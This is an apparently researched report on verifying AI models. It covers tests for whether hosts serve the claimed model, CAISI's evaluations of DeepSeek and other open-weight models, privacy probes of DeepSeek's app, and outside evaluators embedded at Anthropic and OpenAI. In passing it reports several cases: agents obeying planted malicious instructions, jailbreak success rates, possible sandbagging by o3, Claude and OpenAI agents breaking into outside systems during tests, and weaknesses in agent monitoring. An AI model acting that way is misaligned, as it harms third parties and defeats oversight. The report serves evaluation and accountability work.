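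In summer 2024, they then compared 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had published. Eleven endpoints failed, meaning their distributions of answers differed from those of Meta's weights. Amazon Bedrock and Perplexity had the most failures, and one of Perplexity's endpoints was about as far from Meta's weights as a different company's model was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The three researchers disclosed that one of them, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, and said that no host saw the results before publication.

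The method has since become cheap. The test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) works much like the colour example. It asks five simple multiple-choice questions 50 times each, calculates a chi-squared result for each question and combines the five results. The auditor first collects 1,000 reference answers per question and can reuse them later. For the four models in the paper's cost analysis, the test made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

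### How often the tests go wrong

These figures come from complete swaps of one model for another, and quantized copies are harder to detect. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish text from four models and text from their quantized versions, but the classifiers did no better than chance. Benchmarks hardly helped either. Llama-3-70B, for example, scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% in an 8-bit version. When Cai and colleagues applied the equality test to smaller quantized models, its power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, its false-alarm rate. Gao and colleagues reported a much higher median power, though their median also covers watermarking and larger models.

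An honest host can also fail the tests. Cai and colleagues ran models on their own machines with randomness switched off and sent 100 prompts to the same models on several hosts. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because the hosts' hardware and software did the arithmetic slightly differently.

In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Tencent compared six outside hosts of a DeepSeek model with DeepSeek's own API. The test sends 12 fixed prompts many times and measures how far the answers depart from the reference probabilities, with a score near zero for a perfect match. DeepSeek's own service passed with a score of −0.0007 when compared with itself. All six hosts failed, with scores between 0.12 and 0.57. After a correction for multiple tests, the probability of such a result by chance was 0.00035 for each host. Tencent has its own cloud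 business, which was not among the six.

Wu and colleagues note that a failure does not identify a changed model, lower precision or a different serving policy as the cause. Their only control was DeepSeek's own service, so the experiment shows that an endpoint passes when compared with itself, but not that an honest host would pass with the right weights on different hardware. If every such host would fail, a failure is very weak evidence of substitution. Most of Miao and colleagues' controls have the same weakness, because they also compare a developer's API with itself. In the older Llama audit, 20 of 31 endpoints passed, which suggests that different hosts can pass such a test, but that test was probably less sensitive.

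A host that fails the identity test also does not necessarily give worse answers. Wu and colleagues found little connection between their test scores and the hosts' accuracy on a set of difficult science questions. On Terminal-Bench, where an agent carries out tasks by typing commands, one host with unusually large occasional deviations succeeded in 82.6% of the tasks that used the model least and 13.6% of those that used it most. However, long tasks are harder on any host, and the researchers ran the benchmark and the identity test at different times. They treat the connection between the deviations and the lower success rate as a hypothesis.

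Small changes in configuration can also make the test fail. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only its settings. For one DeepSeek model, instructions such as answering in lowercase or in a particular data format made the test fail at least 99% of the time. If the agreement defines the system by its weights, this is a false alarm, because the host serves the right weights. Under the functional definition above, the test has correctly detected a different service, because the host has changed I, the system prompt. An evaluator should decide before running the test whether it is meant to check the weights or the service as a whole.

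### A test that needs the host's help

Another approach puts a hidden signal in the model's reasoning summary, the short account of its reasoning that some services show next to an answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the auditor gives each model a secret set of words, about 30% of its vocabulary, and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words more often in its summaries. In a 200-word summary, chance alone might produce about 60 words from the set. If the auditor finds 90, the named model's add-on was almost certainly in use, whereas a count of 60 means another model may have written the summary.

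Zhang and colleagues set the test's false alarm rate at 1%. On average, it then detected 99.9% of substitutions in mathematics, 97.5% in general questions and 100% in coding. Its worst result for any pair of models was 87.4%. These experiments used four small models with at most 7 billion parameters. Quantization was again sometimes hard to detect. The test detected an 8-bit copy of the smallest model only 11% of the time in mathematics and 4% in coding, although it did well with the other three models.

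The auditor has to enrol every model in advance, and the host has to use the add-on whenever it writes a summary. The method therefore suits a contract or a regulator's inspection better than a surprise test. It also verifies only the summary, so a host that produces answers and summaries separately can attach a genuine summary to another model's answer.

A dishonest host can defeat tests that rely on outputs. Cai, Wu, Miao and their colleagues all acknowledge this limitation of their methods, and in Zhang and colleagues' hardest case, 62.9% of forged summaries passed. A pass is therefore useful evidence that a host has made no accidental change, but much weaker evidence if the host wants to deceive the auditor. Remote attestation, in which secure hardware signs a statement of the software it is running, offers stronger proof of identity.

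### Closed models have no independent reference

The auditor can download the weights of Llama or Kimi and generate as many reference answers as needed, with known settings. Only the developer and its licensed hosts can do this with a closed model. The auditor's best substitute is usually the developer's own API, which Miao and colleagues used for models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

Comparing a reseller's endpoint with the developer's can show that the two behave alike, which is often what a customer wants to know. The same method could check whether Anthropic's API and Bedrock are equivalent. But the developer's endpoint is also a hosted service, and it may be the one that has gone wrong, as in Anthropic's 2025 faults. Even if the two endpoints agree, both may have changed in the same way. Stored reference answers also go out of date when the developer updates its service, and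 the auditor may not hear about the update.

The comparison doesn't help when the developer's own service is in question. An auditor can detect a change by comparing the service's answers today with last month's, but can't tell which version matches the model that the developer evaluated before release. Comparing token probabilities is more sensitive but isn't always possible. According to Cai and colleagues, neither Anthropic's API nor Bedrock provided them in March 2025.

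Sometimes the auditor doesn't know which reference to use. In *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, Xi (2026) investigated Ox Alpha, a model that appeared on the marketplace OpenRouter on 20 August 2026 without its developer's name. Xi narrowed 422 candidates to 6 by comparing Ox Alpha's context limit and maximum answer length with the marketplace's catalogue. Model families divide text into tokens differently, so Xi then compared token counts. On every paired prompt, short or long, Ox Alpha's reported count was exactly 75 higher than that of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The simplest explanation was that both models divided text in the same way and Ox Alpha had a hidden system prompt of fixed length.

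On 26 August, three days after Xi's measurements, Z.ai revealed that the model was GLM-5.3-Flash. Xi had identified the right family from the token counts, but needed the published limits to choose between versions because the older GLM-5.2 showed the same constant pattern. A quantized copy would divide text the same way as the original, so this method could not have shown whether the host was running one.

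## DeepSeek: tested as downloaded weights and as a hosted service

DeepSeek has published the weights of its main models and also runs them itself, through an API and a chatbot app. Government bodies have examined the weights and the app separately. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, ran DeepSeek's weights without going through the company's service. Data-protection authorities in South Korea, Italy and Germany investigated the app to find out what happened to people's data.

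### CAISI's 2025 evaluation

On 30 September 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It reports that CAISI, which is part of NIST, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

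NIST's announcement does not describe the set-up. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that CAISI ran the models' weights locally rather than using the vendors' APIs. That can be true only of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the weights of the other three models, so CAISI presumably used an API for those. "Locally" probably meant on cloud servers under CAISI's control, which is what its later reports describe.

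CAISI listed some of the 2025 scores again that December, when it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
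| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the fairest comparison for an open-weight model, on three of these four benchmarks, but NIST emphasised that the best US model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark.

DeepSeek's models did much worse on security. Agents built on R1-0528, its most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the US frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. With a common jailbreak (a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals), R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models. Ticong reports that V3.1 did so in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese. CAISI ran the weights itself, so this bias must come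 from the model rather than a filter on DeepSeek's servers.

### The evaluations of 2026

CAISI kept the same basic arrangement for models whose weights were already public.

| Model | Results published | How the evaluators ran it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | On cloud GPUs | About 8 months behind the best US models |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 17 July 2026 | On CAISI's own cloud servers | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
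| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 23 July 2026, with the UK's AI Security Institute | Before the weights were public | Completed a simulated network attack in 1 of 10 attempts |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the set-up most clearly. CAISI downloaded the Z.ai and DeepSeek weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud-based servers. It reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through APIs. It did not test the Z.ai and DeepSeek models through their developers' APIs or through other companies that host them, and it warns that results from those services might differ, especially for security and safeguards.

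Running the weights still required some guesses about how the developer runs them. CAISI used an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because a marketplace listing suggested that Z.ai served that version to its own users. It also used a prompt format that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, because scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks to rule out mistakes in its set-up. Reproducing results is a good way to check the model's abilities, but not to find out which filters Z.ai puts around the model.

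The filters matter most when CAISI compares refusals. It tested the US models with the safeguards the public gets, including any classifiers, and the Chinese models with no added safeguards, as they would run if downloaded. This is a sensible way to estimate how easily people could misuse each model, but it compares complete US services with Chinese weights alone. Someone using Z.ai's chatbot might encounter filters that CAISI never tested.

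For tests of maximum ability, CAISI instead used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the outer safeguards off. The public versions of these models have these safeguards on, so CAISI needed special access from the developers or their hosts. It did not need permission to run GLM-5.2 without filters.

GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on ten longer tasks that required building working attacks on the software that runs web pages in Chrome. CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound because it used only prompts and did not try a version of the model with the refusals removed. CAISI had the weights, but its assessment reports no tests that used activations, gradients or fine-tuning. It could have used up to AL3 access to the model itself, but most of its tests could have run through an ordinary API.

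The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows why independent tests are useful even without white-box methods. DeepSeek's own results put V4 roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, included some that were not public, and found V4 closer to the eight-month-old GPT-5. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputed CAISI's finding that the gap between the US and China was widening, because an independent index showed that it was roughly constant. Outsiders can run V4, but they can't repeat CAISI's tests on the non-public benchmarks.

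In that evaluation, V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI calculated this from DeepSeek's list prices, even though it ran the model on other machines, so the result is partly about DeepSeek's service. Customers of a host with different prices would need to redo the calculation.

Kimi K3 was the exception to the usual arrangement. Moonshot released it on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes published their findings on 23 July, so they must have used either a hosted service or a copy that Moonshot supplied. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 completed a 32-step attack on a deliberately vulnerable network in one of ten attempts, after the evaluators had given it initial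 access. Testing K3 before the weights came out gave the evaluators a chance to warn people beforehand, which matters because a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### South Korea's investigation of the app

None of CAISI's tests could show where DeepSeek's app sends a user's prompts. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) investigated that question in early 2025. In February it suspended new downloads of the app after DeepSeek acknowledged that it had not taken some of the country's data-protection rules into account.

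The PIPC announced its findings on 24 April. AFP's *S. Korea says DeepSeek transferred data to Chinese company without consent* (2025) reported that, while the app was still available for download, DeepSeek had sent users' prompts, along with device, network and app information, to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology without the users' consent. Volcano Engine is a cloud platform affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses over data transfers* (2025) puts the total number of recipients at four to five companies in China and the United States.

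DeepSeek told the PIPC that it had sent the information to Volcano Engine to improve the user experience, and that it had blocked the transfer of prompts from 10 April, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules*. During the investigation, the company also added an opt-out function on 17 March and agreed to follow Korea's stricter guidelines on personal data in AI training, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). It also introduced age checks. It had previously said that it collected no data from children under 14, but it had not checked users' ages.

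The PIPC recommended that DeepSeek immediately delete the prompts it had passed to Volcano Engine, appoint a representative in South Korea and improve its security. Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) explains that the recommendations would have the force of an official correction order if DeepSeek accepted them within 10 days, and that DeepSeek would then have to report what it had done.

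These powers over the service got results within weeks. But the prompts were on another company's machines in China, so the PIPC depended largely on DeepSeek's assurance that they had been deleted. It could check from Seoul whether the app on a phone still contacted Volcano Engine directly. But if DeepSeek's own servers received the prompts first and forwarded them, the phone's traffic would look the same whether or not the forwarding had stopped.

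### Italy and Germany

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, got much less cooperation. In late January 2025 it asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected, why, and whether they stored it in China. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called this answer entirely insufficient, and on 30 January it ordered them to immediately restrict the processing of Italian users' data. The order did not let the Garante inspect DeepSeek's servers.

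In Germany, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google on 27 June 2025 as illegal content because of unlawful data transfers to China. The two companies then had to review the report and decide whether to block the app in Germany. They could limit who installed it, but could not show the authority what DeepSeek did with data it had already collected.

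DeepSeek disclosed some of what the authorities wanted to know. According to The Soufan Center (2025), the company states in its privacy policy that it stores data from its hosted models, including chat histories and keystroke patterns, on servers in China. But the policy is only the company's own description, and it omitted some of the information that Korean law requires.

### What the weights and the service can each show

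The table compares what an evaluator could learn from the two without DeepSeek's help.

| Question | Weights on the evaluator's machines | DeepSeek's own service |
|---|---|---|
| What is the most the model can do? | The evaluator can fine-tune it and remove its refusals | Filters and account rules limit the tests |
| Does it have hidden behaviour? | White-box methods can search for it | Only queries are possible |
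| How well do the filters work? | The weights don't include them | Queries show the combined effect |
| Where do prompts go? | Nowhere, unless the evaluator's own software sends them | Only the traffic leaving the user's device is visible |
| What did the latest update change? | The evaluator has to wait for new weights | Queries can reveal a change but not its cause |

Suppose an evaluator sends 100 harmful requests to a downloaded model and it answers 60 of them. The developer's hosted service runs the same weights but filters out 45 of those 60 requests, so it answers only 15. Both results are correct, but 15 describes the risk from people who use the hosted service, while 60 is the minimum for people who run the weights themselves, since they can also retrain the model to refuse less. A report that gives either number for "DeepSeek" without identifying the system tested will mislead some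 readers.

Even the name of a downloaded model can be ambiguous. In May 2025, Willison's running log of DeepSeek releases (Willison, 2026) recorded a change in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. The command for the 8-billion-parameter "deepseek-r1" fetched a model built on Meta's Llama one week and one built on Alibaba's Qwen3 the next. Neither was the full R1, which has 685 billion parameters. An agreement that defines the system by its weights should therefore identify the exact files.

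### Whether open weights solve the access problem

The best argument that they do is that CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without asking a foreign company for anything. DeepSeek could tell the Garante that European law did not apply to it, but it had no comparable way to stop a laboratory from running files it had already published, and it could not watch the tests or interfere with them. Other researchers can repeat the work on the same files years later. Published files can also reveal things that nobody announced. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the configuration files of Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model at its launch, showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3.

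Hartford, who develops models without refusals, makes a forceful version of this argument in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. The essay distinguishes three ways of using DeepSeek. Using its app or API sends prompts to China, running the weights at home sends nothing to anyone, and using another company's host puts prompts under that company's privacy controls. The essay accuses NIST of blurring these cases by counting downloads while warning about national security. This is a fair criticism of NIST's announcement, which warns consumers and developers about DeepSeek's models without separating the ways of using them. Hartford's complaint that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models is wrong, because gpt-oss was one of the four US models.

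Hartford also invites readers to run the weights, monitor the network and see that no data leaves the machine. This test addresses the fear that the files themselves are spyware, but not CAISI's findings on agents, which can send data because their users give them tools such as email. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent users' login credentials to the attacker, which could happen just as easily on a home computer. The test also doesn't rule out a hidden trigger that makes the model write insecure code in certain situations.

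The main counterargument is that the weights leave out much of what can harm the app's users. The most serious Korean finding concerned a transfer between two companies, which white-box work on V3.1 could not have uncovered. Training data is also missing. The Soufan Center notes that DeepSeek released R1's weights without documenting the data or publishing all the training code. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that it trained V3's base model on web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. An evaluator can't confirm that account from the weights alone.

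The cost of running the weights also limits who can test them. DeepSeek's V3.2 is 690 GB, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory, and CAISI used data-centre GPUs for V4. A small research group would probably have to rent such machines, so its evaluation would again involve a cloud company. That is less of a problem than depending on the developer, because the group can choose its host and move the weights if the terms are bad.

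A good evaluation of the weights also can't establish who is using the model or how they have changed it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the US economy, but that much of this use was hard to track. It also warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave. Hosts can run the same weights differently, so a company can use a result from CAISI's servers to decide what to look for in its own installation, but the result doesn't replace testing that installation.

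Open weights let evaluators study a model's abilities without the developer's consent, but they give almost no access to the service around it. They help only when the developer publishes the version that people are using. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, DeepSeek released V3.2 in the same week as CAISI's 2025 report, so the report didn't cover the newest model. In August 2026, Willison found that DeepSeek's latest V4 Pro was available only through an API. He could not confirm that the weights would follow, though earlier releases made it likely. Until they did, an outside evaluator could only query the new version, as with a closed model.

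## Evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their main models secret, so an outside evaluator needs their cooperation for anything deeper than queries. In autumn 2026, both companies agreed to let evaluators work alongside their staff. Anthropic defines this access mainly by comparison with the job of its own risk assessors, and evaluators see roughly what those assessors see. OpenAI has agreed with each evaluator on a separate set of models, records and questions.

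### How access widened

In 2025, outside evaluators usually received a model shortly before its release, and those evaluating Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most. OpenAI said in its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that assessors of o3 got early checkpoints and the final release candidates. Still, the nonprofit METR could not rule out that o3 had deliberately underperformed.

In November 2025, OpenAI described its outside evaluations as open-ended tests in which each team applied its own methods. For GPT-5, the tests covered deception, hacking and planning laboratory experiments, among other topics. The teams could test only the versions OpenAI gave them.

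METR got a different kind of access when it began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, which explain how dangerous the company believes its models are. For the first review, published in October 2025, Anthropic shared internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. METR tried to mark the conclusions that relied on this non-public evidence so readers could tell which they had to take on trust.

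METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a broader exercise. Several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed each company as a whole and planned to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for a release. This kind of assessment can cover a model that a company uses internally and never sells. However, each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish.

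Some evaluators also worked inside the companies for short periods. In an exercise METR published in March 2026, a staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit went to OpenAI to investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later said that analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

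On 12 September, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei promised "ongoing, employee-like access" for outside evaluators. As quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), his promise was that evaluators were to verify that the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman made a similar promise the same day.

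### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

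Otherwise, Anthropic's staff can share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic withholds the architecture because it fears leaks, as evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The company says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when an assessment really needs them. METR also keeps the team separate, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

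METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto these assessments, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may then state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

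UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which retells a TechCrunch report, lists customer data, lawyers' advice and model architecture among the categories Anthropic can redact. METR's team normally can't see these three things anyway, so Anthropic will rarely have much to remove if there are no other categories. If there are others, such as details of training methods, the right to redact could affect the evidence in most reports.

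METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object publicly | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second tier | METR |

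SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face.

Anthropic expects evaluators to have expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. For Anthropic, expertise includes recognising when a test has failed, for instance because a model is only pretending to be aligned. According to Clubic, an independent evaluator owns no shares in the company and does not depend on it for money or operations.

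### What the withheld evidence changed

That autumn, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. It wrote both outside the new arrangement, but together they show what non-public evidence can add.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

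The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples did not change the overall verdict, because it did not depend much on monitoring. But someone who read only the public version might have accepted the same verdict partly because the monitoring looked good, and would then have had too much confidence in it once the models became more capable.

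The second review came out on 5 November, after the nonprofit METR had spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of mid-July were low. It also thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

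According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a companion report estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher because it included unreleased models, so an evaluator restricted to the public models could not have corrected Anthropic's figure.

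Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the details from the public, but it does not explain why a second independent team could not check them in confidence.

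A formal right to block publication did not reliably indicate how much readers would see. Anthropic could veto the October review but redacted nothing from it, whereas it removed most of the key evidence from the November work. The October review relied on a document that Anthropic had already written, while the November team had seen live data on unreleased models. Deeper access may therefore lead to both better conclusions and more redactions.

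Preparing to share records can reveal problems. In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of what the model did. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

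If the agreement had given METR only the 141,000 transcripts that Anthropic considered relevant, the company's mistake would have limited METR too. A right to see whatever staff can see includes records that nobody has yet recognised as important. However, all four incidents took place in tests built by the same outside partner, and a wrong setting had connected the test environment to the internet. Anthropic's transcripts show what Claude did, but an evaluator might also need the partner's records to find out why the setting was wrong.

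### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These can include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, depending on what each evaluation requires. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces much of the detail.

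| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Selected models and records; staff approved in advance |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a broader study of monitoring is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results about internal-only models |
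| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings |

METR can sample checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run, in which the model is rewarded for success at its tasks. It can also read what the model did during training and set its own priorities. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October.

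Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI and examine four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developer.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model planned it, someone could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions.

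Information from conversations is harder for Apollo to use. Apollo can publish something an employee has told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. Apollo could publish this if the monitor's logs show the gap. If nobody kept the logs and OpenAI won't confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can tell readers only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

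OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that there is no standard for embedded evaluations yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

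The table compares Anthropic's agreement with METR and OpenAI's with Apollo.

| Point | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the scope | The access of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Four claims and the material needed to test them |
| Duration | Ongoing, by Amodei's promise | Four months |
| Conversations with staff | Open, outside the excluded subjects | Approved staff; others after OpenAI is involved |
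| Information withheld | Customer data, privileged material and architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence |
| Evaluator's reply | Can say whether a redaction was justified | Can explain how a redaction affects the conclusions |

OpenAI's agreement has the clear advantage of listing the four claims Apollo will test, so readers can check whether the final reports answer each one. Six people with an employee's access could spend a year reading documents without testing any particular claim. But if Apollo's staff noticed a serious weakness in how OpenAI protects its weights, they might have no right to investigate it.

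Thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first task in Amodei's description of embedded evaluators. Three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed in October called the announcement a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and wondered why they still had to negotiate after Altman's promise.

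### Scope defined by a role

A right to see "what an employee can see" is closer to a functional definition than to a physical or weights-based one, but it covers a person's job rather than the service that customers receive. The EU's regulation similarly lets the Commission ask for the access that a developer's employees have.

The main advantage of defining an evaluator's access by role is that the access covers changes to the system. Suppose Alder, the developer in the earlier example, agrees in January to show an evaluator one model, one filter and one incident log. In March, Alder replaces the filter and starts using a new model internally. The evaluator still has a right to see the old filter but must negotiate to see the new filter and model. If it had the same access as Alder's risk team, it would see both as soon as the team did.

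The same flexibility can reduce the evaluator's access without any change to the contract. If Alder decides in April that only ten engineers may read the new model's training records, the risk team loses access to them, and so does the evaluator. Alder may have a good security reason, but the agreement could still name a few records that must stay open to the evaluator regardless of the team's permissions.

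It also has to specify which employee, because a risk assessor, a chip engineer and a salesperson at the same company see very different things. Anthropic chose its risk assessment teams, which is sensible for judging the company's claims about risk, but those teams may have no reason to look at the routing software behind one of the 2025 faults.

Evaluators in this role also can't access systems that the company's employees can't. Anthropic's staff can't enter the Bedrock accounts that run Claude, so METR's six evaluators can't either. The same limit applies to OpenAI's models on Bedrock.

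None of the exclusions that Reuters and Clubic list concerns copies of the models run by cloud companies. OpenAI's announcement, as ITPro quotes it, doesn't include those copies among the resources either. Even an explicit promise to include them would have little effect without the cloud company's consent.

Excluding customer data creates another gap in services that Anthropic runs itself, such as Claude Platform on AWS. An evaluator with an employee's access might see the settings and filters but not the conversations in which the service failed. Anthropic has good privacy reasons for the exclusion, but the evaluator would have to rely on summaries, test conversations or customers who agree to share their conversations.

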